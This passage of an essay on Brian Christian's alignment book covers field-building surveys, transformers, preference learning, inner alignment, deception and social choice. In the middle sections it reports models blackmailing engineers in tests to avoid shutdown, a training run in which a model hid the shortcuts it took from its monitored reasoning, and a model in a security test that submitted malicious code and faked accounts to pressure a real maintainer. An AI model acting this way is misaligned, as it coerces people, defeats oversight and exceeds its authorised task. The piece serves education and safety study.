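None of the available surveys measures how many people took up AI safety because of this book. The closest evidence is about other routes. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the organiser of a survey by the group AI Safety Support estimated, from when the answers arrived, that half of its respondents came from Rob Miles's audience. This shows only how people heard about the survey, and some of them could have read Christian long before they watched Miles.

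The organiser also estimated from memory that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for some kind of help without knowing it already existed. This estimate is very rough, but even 20% would be a decent reason to maintain reading lists.

Surveys of the effective altruism movement are more exact, though they record how people first heard of the movement, not how they came to AI safety. In one, 24.6% of the most recent joiners had heard of it through 80,000 Hours and about 9% through a book, article or blog post. In the movement's 2020 survey, about 7% of respondents named a podcast. Even a large influence from Christian would be hard to find in these figures, because his book shares a category with every article and blog post, and someone who started with his interview might have ticked either "podcast" or "80,000 Hours". Still, if the pattern is at all similar for AI safety, the interview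 may have brought in as many people as the book did, and Christian may have missed out on more new readers by losing first place in the compilation than by being left off any reading list.

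## What the book leaves out for aspiring researchers

### From word embeddings to assistants

The language models in Christian's book are a generation older than the ones people now use as assistants. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had concentrated on word embeddings and would say more about transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and later models, if he rewrote the book.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these lists by tracking which words tend to occur near each other, so "nurse" gets a list similar to that of "doctor". That list may also be closer to the one for "woman" than to the one for "man", which makes embeddings a good subject for a book about bias. But each word has only one list, so "bank" has the same numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank". A transformer starts with such lists and then revises them in context. In each layer,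 it calculates how relevant the earlier words are to the current one and mixes in information from them in proportion, an operation called attention. After "river", the list for "bank" reflects water instead of money. The last layer turns the result into a probability for every possible next word, and the model writes an answer by picking one word after another.

Companies use preference learning to turn such a model into an assistant. The method is the one behind the backflip, except that people compare two answers instead of two clips. Christian was already following OpenAI's early work of this kind, on summaries, when he spoke to Wiblin. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable without letting the model drift too far from what it was. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give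 the ideal result:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, and a model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time. If the curt answer scores 0 and the helpful one scores 3, their weights become 0.9 and about 2.0, so the helpful answer's probability rises to 69%. Because the old probability stays in the formula, what the model learned in its first training, on huge amounts of text, still matters.

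Training on human feedback about conversations worked reasonably well for chatbots but not for models that take actions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. The paper attributes this largely to gaps in the safety training, which was mostly human feedback on chat and had no examples of tool use.

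Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like ones.

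The advice followed *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These experiments used older models, and a 19% rate of blackmail is not safe. Still, the finding that examples alone teach too little would make sense to anyone who had read Christian on the car that copied human drivers and never learned to recover from a mistake. But that reader wouldn't know how to run a comparison like this, for example how to write the documents or how to tell whether a model has absorbed the constitution or can only recite it.

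### Tree senility and inner alignment

In the early 1990s Dave Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a flat grid world with food, trees and predators. Each agent had its own reward function, which fixed how much it liked things such as food, and it learned over its lifetime to get more of what it liked. Its offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' reward functions, with random mutations. Agents with useful likings survived and reproduced more, so those likings spread without Ackley and Littman choosing them.

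Agents that liked all food could eat everything around them and then starve, so the most successful ones liked food only if they approached it from certain directions. Agents also evolved a liking for trees, which hid them from predators. This did no harm while an agent was young and not very good at getting what it liked. With practice, it became so good at staying near trees that it stopped leaving them and starved. Ackley called this tree senility. It set in after the agents had reproduced, so evolution never eliminated it.

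Christian told Wiblin that the lesson of the story is that people who train agents should think about the whole course of learning, not only the finished behaviour. The story is also a good introduction to inner alignment, the question of whether the goal a trained system has acquired matches the objective its designers trained it on.

The bicycle rode in circles because its reward function was badly written, so its designers could fix the problem by correcting the points. A system can also go wrong when the reward function is correct. Suppose a robot earns a point for each parcel it brings to the right flat, and during training the right flat always has its light on. The robot may learn to go to whichever flat is lit. It gets full marks until someone in the wrong flat leaves a light on, and a more capable robot would only reach the wrong flat sooner. Similarly, in Ackley and Littman's simulated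 world, evolution favoured reproduction, but the agents acquired a liking for trees.

The comparison isn't perfect. Tree senility hardly counts as a failure by evolution's standard, because the old agents had already reproduced. It is a failure only for someone who wanted them to stay alive. This is worrying for AI because training corrects only what it measures, so a goal that was harmless in training can do damage in situations that training never covered. Ackley and Littman could also read each agent's reward function directly, while a neural network's goal, if it has anything so definite, would have to be found among its billions of weights.

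Kutasov and colleagues report a possible example. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate there was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. It may have acquired a narrow goal, or only a patchy set of good habits, and the test scores don't show which. Readers who want to pursue the question could read *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others that introduced the term "inner alignment". 80,000 Hours lists it as an example of theoretical research.

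### Deception

Wiblin observed that deception gets only a handful of short mentions in the book. Christian cited the old advice never to presume malice when incompetence is enough of an explanation. He was more worried about what he called bullshit. A liar knows the truth and wants you to believe something else, whereas a bullshitter says whatever works. His example was a robot at OpenAI that was supposed to move an object to a certain point in space, but moved it to where it only looked right from the camera's angle. Nobody had given it examples that distinguished the two. Christian expected a "long slog" through failures like this before deception became a worry, although he thought it eventually would.

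Two cases from 2026 test that forecast. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise.

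Anyone who relied on the reasoning to catch cheating would have missed a growing share of it, and deception would have had the same result. But the figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything. Training penalized text that admitted to a shortcut, so such text became rarer, which requires no plan on the model's part. The design error is much like the one in the bicycle example. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

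The second case occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs.

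Fake accounts mislead people about who is writing to them, but it is much harder to say whether the model meant to mislead a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated. The reasons it gave for this were invalid, which suggests it was not simply an innocent mistake. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The model was pursuing the task the institute had set, by means the institute had not approved. This doesn't look like Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides how capable it is until nobody can interfere.

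Using whatever reasoning lets the attack go ahead is close to what Christian meant by bullshit, so he was largely right about the kind of failure to expect first. He was less right to place deception last, because both cases had deceptive results without clear evidence of an intention to deceive. Researchers therefore need methods that work even when they can't determine what a model intended. Christian described one to Wiblin, in which researchers ask a model a question, restore it to its earlier state and ask a second question, so that it can't adjust the second answer to fit the first.

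### The chapter Christian never wrote

Most of the book's methods are for learning what one person wants. A tenth chapter would have covered social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, but Christian ran out of time and space. He hadn't realised how much the subject mattered to AI researchers until 2016 or 2017, when he saw Bostrom reading a textbook on it.

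Suppose three people share a household robot and have to decide what it does first. Ana's order is cooking, cleaning, laundry. Ben's is cleaning, laundry, cooking, and Chloe's is laundry, cooking, cleaning. Two of them prefer cooking to cleaning, two prefer cleaning to laundry, and two prefer laundry to cooking, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model can't represent this cycle because it gives each task a single score. If cooking scores higher than cleaning, and cleaning higher than laundry, then laundry can't score higher than cooking. If the model learned from equal numbers of comparisons by all three people, it would give every task the same score and predict an even split on each pair, when the real split is two to one.

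The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method that always turns people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all three of the following conditions. The method must rank one option above another whenever everyone does, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person decide everything.

Preference learning can fail a minority even when it isn't circular. If 60% of people prefer formal answers and 40% prefer friendly ones, the reward model learns to score formal answers about 0.41 points higher. An assistant that only maximises the score will be formal with everyone.

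Christian's own example was someone whose two-year-old had used their Spotify account and ruined the recommendations. A system could solve that by working out that two people share the account. The problem is harder when everybody has to live with the same decision. Christian also hoped that people might work out what a country should aim for by comparing two imaginary societies, the way they compare backflips. He admitted this was dreamy, and people would probably disagree about which society was flourishing.

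Researchers who train an assistant have to ask whose preferences the training data contain, and the book gives them little help with that. Christian noted that many theoretical papers imagine a human, H, who builds a robot, R, to do what H wants. But GPT-3's users hadn't built it and couldn't retrain it at will, and OpenAI could cut off their access. Claude's constitution likewise describes the values that one company wants for a system that many people use.

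### Learning to do research

The book has no exercises, code, or advice on choosing a research problem, although Christian tells good stories about people who chose well. Around 2012 a mentor told Been Kim, later a researcher at Google Brain, not to worry about explaining what neural networks do, since they worked. She persisted, and the mentor eventually took up the subject too. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to tell such stories when persistence paid off. A student also has to know when to give up. In late 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, announced that its main line of research hadn't worked out, and Wiblin thought it was brave to admit this.

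80,000 Hours quotes two rough hiring tests for engineers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview someone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. For theoretical research, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was open to people with no research background as of 2023, but looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

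It isn't clear that either engineering test still holds. Now that AI writes much of the code, a few hundred hours is probably too generous for many papers, and a program that runs is weaker evidence of the submitter's ability. The skill behind the tests probably matters as much as before, because someone still has to notice when a program runs but gives the wrong answer. A sensible version for 2026 might let people use as much AI help as they like to reproduce a paper, but ask them to write down before each run what should happen and why. In the backflip experiment, for example, they could predict what the robot will do if all the comparisons are made at the start.

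80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning. A programmer who wants practice first could build a small grid world, give an agent the faulty bonus from the bicycle example, and see whether it circles. They could then replace the bonus with a potential-based one, and after that train a reward model on a few hundred of their own choices.

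Someone who has never programmed should start with Python and courses in linear algebra, calculus and probability. According to 80,000 Hours, they may well be suited to the work if they are good at breaking problems into parts, testing hypotheses and attending to detail. It warns that preparation may take several years, although some exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than one. For a first exercise, they need only a spreadsheet, in which they could rebuild the COMPAS table with different base rates and see how far apart the false positive rates move.

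### Christian's own move into research

A history for general readers doesn't have to be a training manual. The judges and doctors Christian hoped to reach had no use for programming exercises, and exercises written for the software of 2019 would soon have been out of date. The publishing schedule also excuses some of what is missing on transformers. The gaps on inner alignment and conflicting values are harder to excuse, because both can be explained in words to a reader who never intends to do research, and Christian himself wanted to write about conflicting values.

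Christian himself needed further training to do research. At Oxford he joined a psychology laboratory and worked on a problem the book had raised. Most AI systems, as he explained to Wood, rest on the assumption that people are essentially rational, although everybody sometimes acts on impulse or emotion. His doctoral thesis, *What Humans Want* (2026), is about models of preference, choice and reward in people and machines.

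In one paper from this period, Christian and colleagues asked whether a reward model gets its values only from the people who make the comparisons. An assistant's reward model usually starts as a language model, so it might keep some of that model's leanings. They gave ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the worst thing instead. They then looked at how each reward model ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

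Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher as answers for the greatest thing than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. In an earlier study, Christian had found an especially clear contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

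To rule out other differences between the reward models, the researchers trained their own on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third base, Alibaba's Qwen. Some reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking difference, possibly because that team's method preserved more of the original language model.

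Single words are a crude measure of values, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained were small. Still, they found that a reward model's scores come partly from its base model, though the backflip story could easily suggest that they come entirely from people's choices. A developer who picks a base model is therefore also picking some of the assistant's values. The researchers have published their code, data and trained models, so a reader who can program could try to repeat the experiment.
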